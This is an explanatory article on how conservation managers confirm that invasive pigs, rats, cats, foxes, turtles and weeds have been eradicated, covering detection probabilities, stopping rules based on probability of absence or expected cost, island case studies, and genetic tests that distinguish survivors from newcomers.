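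The counts from the ground hunt allow a rough check. *A local eradication pilot study of methods for feral pig eradication* (Cox, Horn and colleagues, 2022) reports that hunters killed 210 pigs on their first sweep, 47 on the second, and four more in follow-up hunts where they suspected survivors. If the two sweeps were equally good, each found about 78% of the pigs present, and about 14 pigs should have remained after the second, give or take a dozen. The four killed in follow-up hunts are within that range. The Los Angeles Times article *Island pig eradication completed* put the total at 5,036 pigs and the cost at $5 million. The last confirmed kill was in 2006, and monitoring continued up to the announcement in 2007.

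### Why one island's figures may not fit another

The pilot study by Cox and colleagues suggests that 30 kilometres of flying per square kilometre is not enough in some places. In January 2019, they tried to clear the pigs from a 951-hectare peninsula of Auckland Island, which lies south of New Zealand and is covered in dense scrub, forest and tussock grass. A temporary electric fence closed off the neck of the peninsula. A helicopter crew with a high-resolution thermal camera searched first, and five hunters with dogs then swept the ground twice.

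The helicopter flew more than 80 kilometres for every square kilometre, well over twice the Santa Cruz figure. The crew detected 11 of the 14 pigs there, or 79%, and Cox and colleagues believe that a crew without the thermal camera would have detected none. The hunters covered about 18 kilometres per square kilometre on their first sweep, less than half the Santa Cruz figure for ground searching, and killed the four remaining pigs, including one that the helicopter crew had seen and lost. The second sweep found only a boar that had broken through the fence in the meantime. How much searching is enough therefore depends on the vegetation, the equipment and the people, and a programme that borrows a figure from elsewhere has to show that these are similar.

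The 79% is also weak evidence about the chance of finding one last pig under a forest canopy. Ten of the 11 pigs found were in two groups, of seven and three, and a group is easier to spot than a single animal. In effect, the crew made three detections and missed three pigs. The camera operator put the chance of detection at over 99% in tussock, about 60% in tall, tight scrub and under 30% in the rātā forest near the coast. Those are an expert's impressions after repeated flights, and Cox and colleagues say that a rigorous trial in each habitat was not feasible.

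Detection also depends on conditions on the day. Sunshine can warm rocks until they look like animals on a thermal camera, which is partly why the one pig escaped detection. Cox and colleagues discuss an earlier wallaby survey in which human observers did better than a thermal camera. They attribute the result to the sun and to the crew having fixed the camera in position. A single detection probability for thermal cameras taken from either study would be badly wrong for the other.

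### Grids of devices for rats and mice

Aerial baiting leaves no hunting records because the rats die out of sight, so managers have usually waited, commonly for two years, to see whether rats reappear. *Evaluating black rat eradications on islands in the Gulf of California, Mexico* describes this approach on two islands baited from the air in autumn 2007, Farallón de San Ignacio and San Pedro Mártir. It warns that confirming success can take more effort and money than the eradication itself.

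In 2013, Samaniego-Herrera and colleagues published a faster approach called rapid eradication assessment. The manager lays out a grid of detection devices and uses a model to calculate the chance that the grid would detect surviving rodents or their offspring. The model's inputs are g0 and sigma, the two detection numbers from the previous section. In *Optimizing confirmation of invasive species eradication with rapid eradication assessment* (2017), Russell, Binnie and colleagues simulated a range of monitoring plans to see which choices most affected the estimated probability of success.

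Spacing between devices mattered considerably, but only below 60 metres. A small calculation gives the same pattern. Researchers who radio-tracked ship rats in Wellington, New Zealand, found an average sigma of about 25 metres. The table assumes that figure, a single rat on a 100-hectare island, 20 nights of monitoring, and a g0 of 0.02, which I picked for the example. It uses the shortcut from the previous section in the form SSe = 1 − exp(−nights × 2π × g0 × σ² / spacing²).

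| Spacing between devices | Devices needed | SSe for one rat |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 100 | 0.15 |
| 80 m | 156 | 0.22 |
| 60 m | 278 | 0.35 |
| 40 m | 625 | 0.63 |
| 20 m | 2,500 | 0.98 |

Reducing the grid spacing from 100 metres to 60 raises SSe from 0.15 to 0.35. Reducing it from 60 to 20 raises SSe to 0.98, but takes nine times as many devices. If g0 were 0.1 instead of 0.02, however, the 60-metre grid would reach 0.89. The choice between 278 devices and 2,500 thus depends on g0, which few programmes have measured. Russell and colleagues also found that the biology of the target species substantially affects the result, and that managers lack validated field data to put into the model.

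The study also found that monitoring for 15 to 20 nights was optimal. On the 60-metre grid with a g0 of 0.1, SSe is 0.66 after ten nights, 0.89 after 20 and 0.96 after 30, so the last ten nights take as much work as the first ten but add only 0.07. Waiting before monitoring also helps, because survivors that have bred are easier to detect, but waiting longer than a year had a negligible effect. For rodents, most of the second year in the traditional two-year wait looks unnecessary, provided there is a proper search at the end of the first. These results don't support waiting two years and then making only a cursory search.

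Russell and colleagues applied the method to house mice on Isla Pájaros and Isla Muertos, two islands on Mexico's Scorpion Reef, and estimated that it saved managers at least 5% of their costs. Learning the result sooner may be worth more than this modest saving, because other restoration work often has to wait until the mice have gone.

Planners for Lord Howe Island in Australia also used this approach. The Lord Howe Island Rodent Eradication Project's *Rodent Detection Monitoring* gives extra attention to an area where crews would combine ground methods, because failure was most likely there. This applies the relative-risk map by placing detection devices where the removal was weakest, rather than simply where they are easiest to service.

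### Trapping data from many sites

A single site often has too few animals to estimate how well a search detects them. If trappers catch two turtles in a pond in the first session, one in the second and none in the third, excellent traps may have emptied the pond, or poor traps may have missed the turtles that remain. Combining the catches from twenty ponds with the same record would give more information. The totals would be 40, 20 and 0, and such an abrupt end would suggest either that the ponds were empty or that the last turtles were avoiding the traps. Totals of 40, 20 and 10 would instead fit traps that catch half the remaining turtles in each session.

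Red-eared sliders, North American turtles that people keep as pets and release, are a good candidate for this approach because they turn up in many separate ponds. LabOnline's *DNA tracking could combat pest turtles* (2017) reported on a study for the government of Victoria, Australia, that analysed programmes to eradicate or control sliders in southern Europe. The study concluded that eradicating an established pest can be extremely costly, and recommended spending on new monitoring tools and better prevention.

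A pooled average may not describe any actual pond. Suppose traps catch 20% of the remaining turtles per session in half of the ponds, perhaps the weedy ones, and 80% in the others. The average is 50%, and five empty sessions at that rate would give an SSe of 0.97, but the true figure for a weedy pond is 0.67. Averaged over both kinds of pond, SSe is 0.84, well below 0.97, because the higher detection rate in the other ponds cannot make up for what the traps miss in the weedy ones. An analyst therefore has to estimate both the average detection rate and how much it varies between sites. A manager whose pond resembles none of the others should assume even more uncertainty.

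### Searching for an animal known to be there

All of these methods infer the number of missed animals from the ones that people caught. A more direct test is to release or radio-tag some animals, send out searchers who don't know where the animals are, and count how many they find. The Wellington study is a version of this. The researchers could follow each rat by radio, so they could tell what a trap record can't show, which is whether a rat never came across a device or came across one and chose not to interact with it.

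Such tests are expensive, and small ones give weaker evidence than people expect. If searchers find 20 of 20 tagged animals, the true chance of detection could still be as low as 0.86, at 95% confidence. If they find five of five, it could be as low as 0.55. For ethical and practical reasons, few managers want to release fertile rats on an island they have just spent a lot of money clearing.

In the most famous test, published in *Nature* in 2005, Russell and three colleagues put a radio collar on a Norway rat and released it on a rat-free New Zealand island of 9.5 hectares. The rat explored the island and later swam 400 metres across open water to another. It evaded intensive trapping for 18 weeks, until the team caught it with an aggressive combination of detection and trapping methods. The researchers concluded that the usual methods for dense rat populations are unlikely to work on very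 small numbers of rats.

One rat is too few to estimate a detection probability, but it can show that a high estimate is implausible. If the devices had had a 5% chance of catching the rat each night, it would have had only about a 4% chance of evading them for even half of those 18 weeks. This rat had not survived a poisoning or trapping campaign, so it had not been selected for caution. Either it was unusually wary, or being alone on a strange island made an ordinary rat hard to catch. One animal is not enough to tell which, but in either case a manager who had measured g0 in a crowded population would probably overestimate the chance of catching a lone survivor.

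### Survivors are not average animals

Suppose an island has 1,000 rats, of which 990 are bold and ten are shy. A season of trapping catches 99% of the bold rats but only 10% of the shy ones. At the start, the average rat has a 98% chance of capture, and a manager who estimates detection probability from the catch will get a figure close to that. About ten bold rats and nine shy ones survive. Among these 19, the average chance of capture in an identical second season is 57%. After that season, nearly all of the eight or so survivors are shy, and the average drops to 11%. It drops because trapping removed nearly all the bold rats, not because the traps or the rats' behaviour changed. A manager who still uses 98% will be far too confident that none are left.

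Catch-effort modelling alone cannot detect animals that the removal method always misses. In the earlier example, hunters killed 40, 24 and 14 pigs. If the island had also held ten pigs that always hid when they heard a helicopter, the records would have been the same. The model would still have put the starting herd at 100, and after 100 kills the manager would have believed that the island was clear. *Quantitative decision support for eradication* gives this warning about plots of catch against effort and recommends also running a separate monitoring method that can detect the animals the removal method misses. If cameras keep photographing pigs while kills per kilometre fall towards zero, the remaining pigs are avoiding the hunters, and more of the same flying won't solve the problem.

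Animals can also learn caution during the campaign, but managers can limit this. The crews on Santa Cruz tried to kill every pig that witnessed an attack. If a helicopter crew saw a group of pigs too large to kill completely, they left it alone and came back with a baited corral. Ground hunters went in only after the other methods had thinned the herd, so that they would meet pigs singly or in small groups and kill every one. This policy gives up some early kills, but the surviving pigs are easier to shoot and behave like those already in the records, which makes estimates from those records more trustworthy.

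Low numbers change how easy survivors are to detect, even if they aren't wary. A lone rat has no competition for food, so bait may tempt it less. It may also roam further in search of a mate. Roaming could make it easier to detect, since it passes more devices, or harder, since it spends less time near each one. In the formula, doubling sigma quadruples the area a device covers, but only if g0 stays the same, which it probably would not. I doubt that anyone can correct the estimate for these effects by reasoning alone.

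Data from the end of a real campaign help more. *Stochastic population models to identify optimal and cost-effective harvest strategies* (Hamnett, 2024) used 17 months of records from Australia's Kangaroo Island to relate the hours of work per pig killed to the number of pigs left, for ground shooting, remotely triggered traps, poison bait and helicopter culling with thermal equipment. In the simple catch-effort model, halving the herd doubles the hours per pig. A curve fitted to the records can show where a method does worse than that at low numbers, and when to switch to another. *World's largest successful island-wide eradication of invasive pigs* (ConservationBytes, 2026) reported the official declaration that the island was free of the pigs.

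Searchers' performance can also change during an eradication. Cox and colleagues say it is critical to keep hunters motivated when they find few pigs, and that dogs used to regular catches will find the last stage difficult. They suggest taking the dogs back to the mainland for some successful hunts. On the second sweep of their peninsula, the hunters each covered 7.9 hectares an hour, up from 6.6 on the first. They may have known the ground better, or the new routes may have been easier, but they may also have searched less carefully. A detection probability measured in the busy weeks of a removal, when searchers are alert, may not hold during confirmation, when they find nothing on most days.

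### Detection without the animal's cooperation

A trap catches an animal only if the animal comes close and then touches it, while a camera can record any animal that comes close. Suppose a rat has a 20% chance of passing a device on a given night and touches one in ten of the devices it passes. A trap then has a 2% chance of catching the rat each night and a 33% chance over 20 nights. A camera that recorded every rat that passed would have a 99% chance of photographing it over those 20 nights. The gap is widest for the animals that survive trapping, so replacing traps with cameras, or at least adding cameras, removes much of the survivor bias.

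Thermal cameras miss some animals, and their operators spend time on false leads. On the Auckland Island peninsula, the helicopter crew spent almost five hours, about a fifth of their total flying time, checking about 73 heat signatures that turned out to be seals, sea lions or birds.

Dogs find animals by scent and can search between the devices. When a rat reached Great Mercury Island in New Zealand, staff already had a sparse network of devices across the island, and they added more around the place where it had arrived. Kim, Corson and colleagues (2020), in *Rapid eradication assessment (REA)*, extended the model to include several types of device and moving searchers. Adding a trained rodent-detection dog raised the probability of absence more than any other option they compared. This result, too, is only as reliable as the model's estimate of how likely such a dog is to detect a rat.

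For animals that live in water, searchers can test for environmental DNA, the traces that an animal sheds into its surroundings. Kakuda (2019), in *Environmental DNA detection and quantification of invasive red-eared sliders*, studied this method for turtles in ponds and how water quality affects the results. The method can detect a turtle that never enters a trap. But a negative sample is weaker evidence of absence in ponds where DNA breaks down quickly. Where DNA lasts longer, a positive sample may come from a turtle that trappers have already removed, so searchers should look for the turtle again before anyone declares that the eradication has failed.

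### When two methods miss the same animal

A second method helps most when it finds the animals that the first one missed. The usual calculation multiplies the two chances of missing an animal, which assumes that the misses are unrelated. If a helicopter crew and a team with dogs each find 80% of pigs, the calculation gives a combined SSe of 1 − 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.96. But if both teams find every pig in open country and neither can get into the gullies where 20% of survivors live, together they still find only 80%. With a prior of 0.5, the manager would report a PoA of 0.96 when it should be 0.83.

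Search methods can share a weakness for many reasons. A trap and a bait station may rely on the same food. Heavy rain can spoil a night's camera footage and wash away tracks and scent. Cliffs can keep out hunters, dogs and the technicians who service the devices. Two cheap methods with different weaknesses may therefore add more to each other than two that look very different but share a weakness. At Pinnacles National Monument in California, McCann and Garcelon (2008) found that trapping removed most of the feral pigs from 57 square kilometres of fenced land, but removing the rest took a combination of traps, hunters, dogs and "Judas" pigs, which wear radio collars and lead hunters to other pigs. Crews also checked bait sites and walked set routes to find the last ones.

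Testing each method separately won't reveal a shared weakness, because the helicopter and the dogs in the example each score 80% whether or not they miss the same pigs. Both methods have to be tried on the same animals, with a record of which ones escape both. The Auckland Island study came close to this. The helicopter was weakest in forest. Hunters with dogs then covered the same ground and found all three pigs the helicopter crew had never detected. A second sweep on foot made it less likely that the dogs had missed others, but a pig that could avoid both the camera and the dogs would not appear in either count.

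## Choosing when to stop searching and declare success

With a good estimate of detection probability, a manager can calculate the probability of absence (PoA), but must still decide how high it should be before ending the search. A stopping rule is a criterion for when to stop, set before the search ends. Some programmes wait a set number of years without a detection. Others search until PoA passes a threshold such as 95%, or until the expected cost of searching further exceeds the expected cost of wrongly declaring success.

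### Waiting a fixed number of years

Managers usually declare success after two years without a detection for animals and three to five for weeds. A fixed wait requires no model, and a manager short of money cannot shorten it by choosing a more optimistic prior. Managers rely on it most after aerial baiting. Landcare Research emphasizes rules for when to start these operations, because a single operation has to kill every animal. An attempt on Lehua Island in Hawaii failed after crews went ahead with baiting even though rain had given the rats plenty of other food and restrictions limited baiting along the coast.

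A fixed wait doesn't account for how hard anyone searched. Under a two-year rule, managers on two islands would both declare success if they started with a prior of 0.5 and found no survivors for two years. But PoA would be 0.99 on an island where each year's search had a 90% chance of finding a survivor, and 0.55 on one where each year's search was a brief visit with a 10% chance.

Managers wait longer to declare weeds eradicated because the seeds can lie in the soil for years before sprouting. Surveys for growing plants miss these seeds, which can restart the infestation. In *Optimal eradication*, Regan, McCarthy and colleagues (2006) call the idea of being sure that an invasive species has gone "fanciful", partly because of these persistent seed banks.

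A small calculation shows how much dormancy matters. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a field holds one living seed, that such a seed has a 10% chance each year of sprouting and a 20% chance of dying in the ground, and that surveyors never miss a plant. After three years with no plants found, the probability that nothing is left above or below ground is only 0.81. It reaches 0.90 after five years, 0.95 after seven and 0.99 after twelve.

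Extra surveyors would not speed this up, since the surveys are already perfect. More cameras can shorten a search for cats, but managers mostly have to wait for seeds to germinate or die. The length of the wait depends on the species. *Evaluating the feasibility of eradicating an invasion* (2006) found that germination rate and seed longevity were among the strongest influences on how long a weed eradication takes, along with search speed and how reliably crews kill the plants. *Two decades of progress targeting boneseed (Chrysanthemoides monilifera subsp. monilifera)* (2025) calls for detailed monitoring and long-term funding for boneseed, a South African shrub that has spread through south-eastern Australia, because its seeds live so long. A three-year rule would end monitoring dangerously early for a weed like boneseed, and would waste resources on one whose seeds all die within a year.

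### Waiting for a probability threshold

A threshold for the probability of absence (PoA) lets managers count their searching towards a declaration of success, and it makes the accepted risk explicit. If the inputs are right, about one in twenty declarations made as soon as PoA reaches 0.95 should turn out to be false.

New Zealand uses this 0.95 threshold in its campaign to rid wildlife, mainly possums, of bovine tuberculosis. *Quantitative decision support for eradication* explains that managers accept the one-in-twenty risk of being wrong because reaching 0.99 would take much more surveillance, which is expensive. OSPRI, the agency in charge, caps the prior probability of absence at 0.90, even where simulations suggest that control always succeeds, so every zone needs a surveillance sensitivity (SSe) of at least 0.53 to pass.

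By 2018, OSPRI had declared 174 zones free of the disease. If 5% of those declarations had been false, OSPRI would have expected the disease to reappear in five to ten zones by then, but it had reappeared in none. The process therefore seems to have been cautious, partly because many zones had a probability of absence (PoA) well above 0.95 when OSPRI declared them free. However, meeting the threshold in each zone does not give the same confidence for a whole country. If ten zones each have a PoA of exactly 0.95 and their errors are unrelated, there is a 40% chance that at least one declaration is false.

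The main objection to a threshold for declaring success is that nobody can justify setting it at 95%. The same figure applies whether a mistake would mean a week of extra trapping or the loss of a seabird colony.

### Counting the cost of each mistake

Regan and colleagues proposed choosing the stopping point that has the lowest expected cost, counting both the searching and the risk of a false declaration:

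Expected cost = cost of searching so far + (1 − PoA) × cost of a false declaration

The first term grows with every season, while the second shrinks as empty searches raise PoA. The table below uses a prior of 0.5, an SSe of 0.6 per season and a search cost of $100,000 per season. The last three columns give the expected cost, in thousands of dollars, of stopping after each number of empty seasons. The lowest figure in each column is in bold.

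| Empty seasons | PoA | False declaration costs $1m | False declaration costs $10m | False declaration costs $100m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 386 | 2,957 | 28,671 |
| 2 | 0.86 | **338** | 1,579 | 13,993 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 360 | 902 | 6,315 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 425 | 650 | 2,896 |
| 5 | 0.990 | 510 | **601** | 1,514 |
| 6 | 0.996 | 604 | 641 | 1,008 |
| 7 | 0.998 | 702 | 716 | **864** |
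| 8 | 0.999 | 801 | 807 | 865 |

The best stopping point moves from two seasons to five and then to seven as the cost of a mistake rises. A manager with a 95% threshold would stop after four seasons regardless of that cost, which is two seasons too many if a mistake costs $1 million and three too few if it costs $100 million.

The formula is a simplification because it compares stopping dates on the assumption that every search will find nothing. Regan and colleagues also calculated the exact optimum with stochastic dynamic programming, which works backwards through the decisions a manager might face, and found that a simple rule of thumb came close to it. They applied the method to *Helenium amarum*, a North American weed eradicated from Queensland, and concluded that managers had stopped later than the costs justified. CEBRA's *How much surveillance is optimal?*, an online calculator hosted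 by the University of Melbourne, lets people apply the same reasoning without doing the algebra. Its inputs include damage to markets as well as the cost of surveillance and eradication.

The cost rule can also set a different PoA threshold for each place, as Gormley, Anderson and Nugent (2018) did for New Zealand's tuberculosis zones in *Cost‐based optimization of the stopping threshold for local disease surveillance*. They found that the threshold should be higher where surveillance is cheap, because a little more searching costs less than correcting a mistake. The cost of a mistake also depends on how soon somebody notices it. People regularly test livestock on farmland, so they may notice quite soon, but in remote forest the disease could spread for years.

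In an earlier presentation, *Knowing When to Walk Away Doesn't Have to be a Gamble*, Gormley, Nugent and Anderson (2016) worked through an example in which the best threshold was 0.89, below the standard 0.95. They also pointed out that the two costs often favour opposite decisions. Forest is expensive to search, which favours stopping early, but also expensive to treat again, which favours stopping late. It is hard to guess which effect is larger without the calculation.

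### When nobody can price a false declaration

Programme managers can use their accounts to estimate the cost of repeating an eradication, but putting a price on losing a bird species found nowhere else, or the public's trust in the next announcement, is much harder.

A rough estimate of the cost of error is good enough only if every empty season cuts the odds of survival by the same factor. The table assumes this, and in it a tenfold increase in the cost of error adds only two or three seasons. The larger the cost, the more the answer depends on that assumption. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a survivor is an animal that never goes near the devices. In the $100 million column, the best time to stop would still be after seven seasons, but PoA would then be 0.989 instead of 0.998. The expected cost would more than double, to about $1.85 million, and further searching with the same devices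 would hardly reduce it.

The rule gives the best of the available stopping dates, but even that date may carry an unacceptable risk. If wrongly declaring success would be catastrophic, the decision would depend on whether the chance of a survivor was one in a thousand or one in a million, and no eradication programme has data good enough to tell those apart. If the manager treats the loss as infinite, they can never declare success under the formula.

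Expected cost also leaves out people's dislike of large losses. Gormley and colleagues illustrate this with a $500,000 house with a 0.01% chance of being lost in a given year. The expected loss is $50, yet many owners would pay $500 for insurance. They therefore replaced expected cost with expected utility, which also accounts for how much the actual cost could vary. A risk-averse manager then chooses a higher threshold and a risk-taker a lower one. They suggest using the same adjustment to include political consequences and other considerations that are hard to express in money.

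Suppose, for example, that a manager adds one standard deviation of the cost, a measure of how far it typically falls from its average, to the expected cost. In the $1 million column, the best stopping point would move from two seasons to four. This adjustment accounts for the manager's caution, but somebody still has to decide how cautious to be, and that decision can be as arbitrary as the choice of a threshold.

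*Robust decisions for declaring eradication of invasive species* instead uses info-gap theory. The manager sets a limit on the total expected cost and chooses the number of surveys that leaves the most room for error in the estimated chance of survival. With the figures in the $10 million column and a limit of $1 million, the true chance of a survivor after five empty seasons could be five times the estimated 1% before the expected cost exceeded the limit. After nine seasons, it could be 38 times the estimate. Nine seasons is therefore the more robust choice, although five has the lower expected cost.

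If a false declaration cost twice as much, both margins would halve and nine would still be the better choice, so the choice does not depend on the cost of error. This only partly solves the pricing problem, because a manager who cannot price a false declaration cannot tell whether any amount of searching would keep the expected cost within the limit. Uncertainty about the chance of survival is also a reason to search at least as long as the expected-cost rule recommends.

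### The cats of San Nicolas Island

Ramsey and colleagues applied both the threshold and the cost rule to a real campaign on San Nicolas, a 5,896-hectare US Navy island off California. Feral cats there ate native deer mice and a threatened lizard, and carried a parasite dangerous to foxes and sea otters. The charity Island Conservation began removing the cats in June 2009. By April 2010, it had caught 51 in more than 30,000 trap-nights. Teams with dogs removed another four, and staff removed two they came across by chance.

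The total of 57 cats was worryingly low. In 1980, researchers had caught 64 cats on the island and thought as many as 200 were left. If the population was still that large, the traps were missing most of it.

The catch-effort model estimated that there were 59 cats when the campaign started, with a 95% chance that between one and four remained. One was the most likely number, because cameras had repeatedly photographed a single cat with distinctive markings, but the model estimated a 25% chance of two or more. In June, the cameras photographed a second cat, and staff removed both that month. The traps had caught nothing between mid-November and late January, when most of the trapping ended, even though both cats were presumably on the island.

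Staff then had to decide how long to keep looking. They could search on foot for fresh droppings, tracks and scratches, or leave the island's 26 cameras running. The table shows how much effort each rule required if staff used only one of these methods, and how much effort they actually made. A camera-night is one camera running for one night.

| | Searching for sign | Cameras |
|---|---|---|
| PoA of 0.95 | 45 km | 277 camera-nights |
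| PoA of 0.99 | 55 km | 427 camera-nights |
| Lowest expected cost | 75 km | 1,196 camera-nights |
| Done by the end of August 2010 | 270.3 km | 3,294 camera-nights |

The expected-cost figures assume that a false declaration would cost $1.4 million, the price of repeating the whole programme. A kilometre of sign searching cost about $76 and a camera-night only $1.70. This explains why the cost rule required more than four times as many camera-nights as the 95% threshold, but less than twice as many kilometres of sign searching.

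Staff found no more cats. The estimated chance that one remained was below 0.0003 by either method alone, and Ramsey and colleagues advised the managers to declare success. A two-year wait would have lasted until June 2012.

The managers had agreed to a 5% risk of error, then searched until the estimated risk was below 0.03%. They evidently wanted more certainty than they had specified, and people do find it hard to express their attitude to risk as a probability. The extra searching was still reasonable, because at the paper's prices all of it cost about $26,000, less than 2% of the cost of starting again. Ramsey and colleagues found that expected costs rose steeply when staff searched less than the optimum, but only slowly when they searched more.

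A figure as small as 0.0003 was also hard to trust. The estimate for the cameras came from a few photographs of what staff took to be one cat. The other estimate came from sign searches that had ended in January, so it may have overstated how easy the last cats were to find. Ramsey and colleagues recommend running every search method until the end of the removal phase, when it is tested on the last animals, which matter most.

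### Foxes on Phillip Island

The cost rule led to a much bolder recommendation on Phillip Island, which covers about 100 square kilometres off the coast of Victoria, Australia. Foxes had helped reduce the island's little penguins from ten colonies to one, and that colony draws almost 500,000 paying visitors a year. In 2006, managers switched from controlling the foxes to trying to eradicate them. In *When to declare successful eradication of an invasive predator*, Rout, Kirkwood and colleagues estimated that about 11 foxes were left in June 2012, with a plausible range of roughly 5 to 20. They asked how long managers should carry on if nobody detected another fox.

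Management cost A$160,000 a year. Rout and colleagues reasoned that if the managers stopped too soon, they would have to redo six years of work, at a cost of A$960,000. On those figures, the cheapest time to declare success was after three years without a detection, when the probability of success was only 0.69. The expected cost was about A$620,000, nearly half of it from the 31% chance of having stopped too soon.

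A 31% chance of a false declaration is far higher than a 95% threshold would allow, but the managers would have needed about nine years without detecting a fox to pass that threshold. The accepted risk is so high because the penalty assigned to a mistake was low and foxes are difficult to find. The fitted model implies that, at the usual level of effort, a year of baiting had about a 21% chance of killing any particular fox, and a year of spotlight searches had about a 26% chance of revealing one that survived.

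The A$960,000 covered only the repeated work. Rout and colleagues left out lost tourism and harm to wildlife, which they said might reasonably lead managers to wait longer. If a mistake cost 100 times as much as a year of management, or A$16 million, it would be best to stop after as many as nine years without a detection. For an island whose penguins bring in half a million visitors a year, the true cost could easily be several times A$960,000, so I would not rely on three years.

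The probabilities of success may also be too high. The model counted the removal as a success even if one fox remained. It used a population growth rate borrowed from Western Australia, and it assumed that all foxes were equally easy to find, although years of baiting and trapping tend to leave the wary ones.

### Stopping rules without a record of effort

These calculations need good records of search effort, which many programmes lack. *Using sighting records to declare eradication of an invasive species* keeps the expected-cost rule but uses Solow's method to calculate the chance of survival from the pattern of sightings.

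Suppose people reported a weed five times in ten years, the last time at the end of the tenth year, and then reports stopped. With even prior odds, Solow's Bayesian formula gives a 50% chance that the weed is still there after five years without a report, 21% after ten and 5% after twenty. If a false declaration costs 20 times as much as a year of surveys, declaring success after eight years without a report minimizes expected cost. If it costs 200 times as much, the best time is after 21 years. This tenfold increase adds 13 years because five reports give only a rough estimate of how often people would report a surviving weed.

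As with the monk seal, the recommended wait depends on the assumed sighting rate. In the paper, allowing for a declining rate generally lengthened the wait. The paper's simple approximation came close to the exact optimum, so a manager could use the rule without specialist software.

Trappers can also learn from how long each animal took to catch. A trapping campaign failed to eradicate the Asian musk shrew from Ile aux Aigrettes, a nature reserve of only 25 hectares off Mauritius. People had already cleared the island of cats and rats, according to Te Papa's *A glimpse of ancient Mauritius* (2016). A dose of poison strong enough to kill the shrews could also kill the island's rare pink pigeons, so the team swept more than a thousand live traps across the island.

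*The untamed shrew*, a 2008 paper by Solow and colleagues, reanalyses the captures by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the trapping times of the animals that took longest to catch. The estimated number of survivors depends heavily on the shape of this curve. Suppose 100 shrews remain after the easy captures and trapping continues for 60 days. If the traps keep catching about 10% of the remaining shrews each day, fewer than one should be left on average. If the daily rate gradually falls from 10% to 2.5%, about six should be left. In both cases, the traps may be almost empty by the end.

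Solow and colleagues concluded that managers using the method would have seen that the probability of complete eradication was not high. A manager using a 95% threshold would therefore not have declared success. The cost rule would probably have led to the same decision, unless starting again was very cheap, but the paper does not report the costs needed to check. Neither rule would have guaranteed success, since more of the same trapping might have kept missing the same shrews. Solow and colleagues also had the benefit of hindsight, because they knew the campaign had failed when they chose it as their example.

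Musk shrews were still on the island when Field, Copsey and colleagues (2017) tested which baits attracted them, in *Improving capture rate for an invasive species in Mauritius*. The shrews were eating young Telfair's skinks, a threatened lizard, so fewer skinks survived to adulthood.

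## Watching for return and telling survivors from newcomers

A correct declaration of absence can stop being true, because new animals may arrive. In an average year, one or two rats reach Ulva Island, in the far south of New Zealand, by swimming from neighbouring Stewart Island or hiding in visitors' gear. If they arrive at random, the chance of no arrivals in a given year is between 14% and 37%. A probability of absence (PoA) of 0.99 would therefore drop to between 0.13 and 0.36 within a year if nobody trapped the newcomers.

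The Department of Conservation's *Rat detections on predator free island highlights importance of biosecurity network* (2026) describes how hard it is to know when an incursion is over. In January 2026, staff found a dead rat in a trap on Ulva. They searched harder for two months, including with a detection dog, found no other sign of rats, and wound down the response in early March. On 13 March, a camera photographed another rat, and staff have since trapped two. The department counts this as a second incursion, but a rat that arrived with the January one and went undetected for two months would have looked the same on camera.

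### Did the method fail, or the border?

If an animal found after a declaration is a survivor, there may be others anywhere on the island. The manager then has to search everywhere, preferably with methods that survivors have not learnt to avoid, and should doubt the detection probabilities behind the declaration. If the animal is a newcomer, the removal may have been complete. The manager can then concentrate the search where the animal landed, and prevent further arrivals by inspecting boats or clearing the island it came from.

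Managers of the Bischof Islands, part of the Haida Gwaii archipelago off western Canada, tried to eradicate brown rats in 2003 and 2011, and cameras photographed rats after both attempts. Sjodin, Irvine and colleagues (2020), in *Rattus population genomics across the Haida Gwaii archipelago*, compared DNA from 28 rats caught on the Bischofs before eradication with DNA from 21 caught afterwards, and with DNA from rats on other islands. The later rats had all come from nearby Lyell Island, although the two attempts had given managers good reason to suspect their method. A third, heavier baiting would have cleared the Bischofs only until more rats arrived from Lyell.

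The comparison works because rats on separate islands breed mostly among themselves, so gene variants that are common on one island can be rare on another. Suppose a newly caught rat carries ten variants, each found in 60% of the island's original rats but only 30% of the rats at the nearest port. If the variants are inherited independently, this combination is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely in a survivor as in a stowaway from that port. A manager who had thought there was a 10% chance that the rat was a survivor should now raise that to 99%. Sjodin and colleagues used more than 10,000 points in the DNA of each species, so they could distinguish even islands whose rats were quite closely related.

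The method cannot separate populations that regularly interbreed. Detecting interbreeding before an eradication is still useful, because clearing only one of two islands is pointless if rats move freely between them. Sjodin and colleagues identified six islands or groups of islands in Haida Gwaii that managers could clear as units with less risk of reinvasion, though some would still need precautions against new arrivals.

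Genetic samples can also help estimate how many animals survived a failed removal. A population that shrinks to a few animals loses many of its rarer gene variants, and the loss can still be detected in their descendants. *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* uses this to estimate how many rats survived a 2011 baiting of Henderson Island, in the South Pacific. If only a handful survived, a second attempt might need only a small change to the baiting, but hundreds of survivors would call for a different plan.

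### When nobody kept samples

All of this depends on having DNA from the original population, and Sjodin and colleagues say that the lack of it often prevents an answer. Without it, a close match to rats on a neighbouring island is still good evidence that a rat is a newcomer. But a rat that matches none of the neighbouring populations could be a survivor or could have come from a port where nobody took samples.

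Managers then have to rely on weaker clues. On two other Haida Gwaii islands, Faraday and Murchison, they had eradicated black rats, and the rats found later were brown rats, so the difference in species suggested an invasion. A single adult beside a jetty suggests a stowaway. Young rats in several nests show that a population has been breeding for a while, but its founders could have survived the poison or landed unnoticed. If the clues are inconclusive, the manager has to pay both to search the whole island and to tighten the border. Keeping an ear from a few dozen of the rats that a programme kills anyway costs far less.

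Even with samples, getting an answer can take months, but crews have to respond within days. Sjodin, Irvine and Russello (2020), in *RapidRat*, developed a ready-made genetic test for Haida Gwaii that identifies a rat's species and likely home population more quickly. The slower methods are still useful for deciding what to change before the next eradication. On Tetiaroa, an atoll in French Polynesia, managers cleared two islets of rats in 2020 and later detected another rat. According to *Rat biosecurity surveillance and response following eradication on a tropical atoll* (2023), the rat's DNA and information from other people showed that the eradication had worked and rats had recolonised from a nearby islet.

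### Great Mercury Island: searching around a known arrival

The Department of Conservation and the island's private owners removed rats and cats from Great Mercury Island, off New Zealand's Coromandel coast, in 2014 and declared it pest free in May 2016. The public can still land on its beaches. The department's *Ahuahu-Great Mercury Island* asks boat owners to check for chewed wiring and holes in bags, seal their food and load in daylight, since most pests come aboard at night. These precautions reduce arrivals but can't stop them all, and a rat later reached the island.

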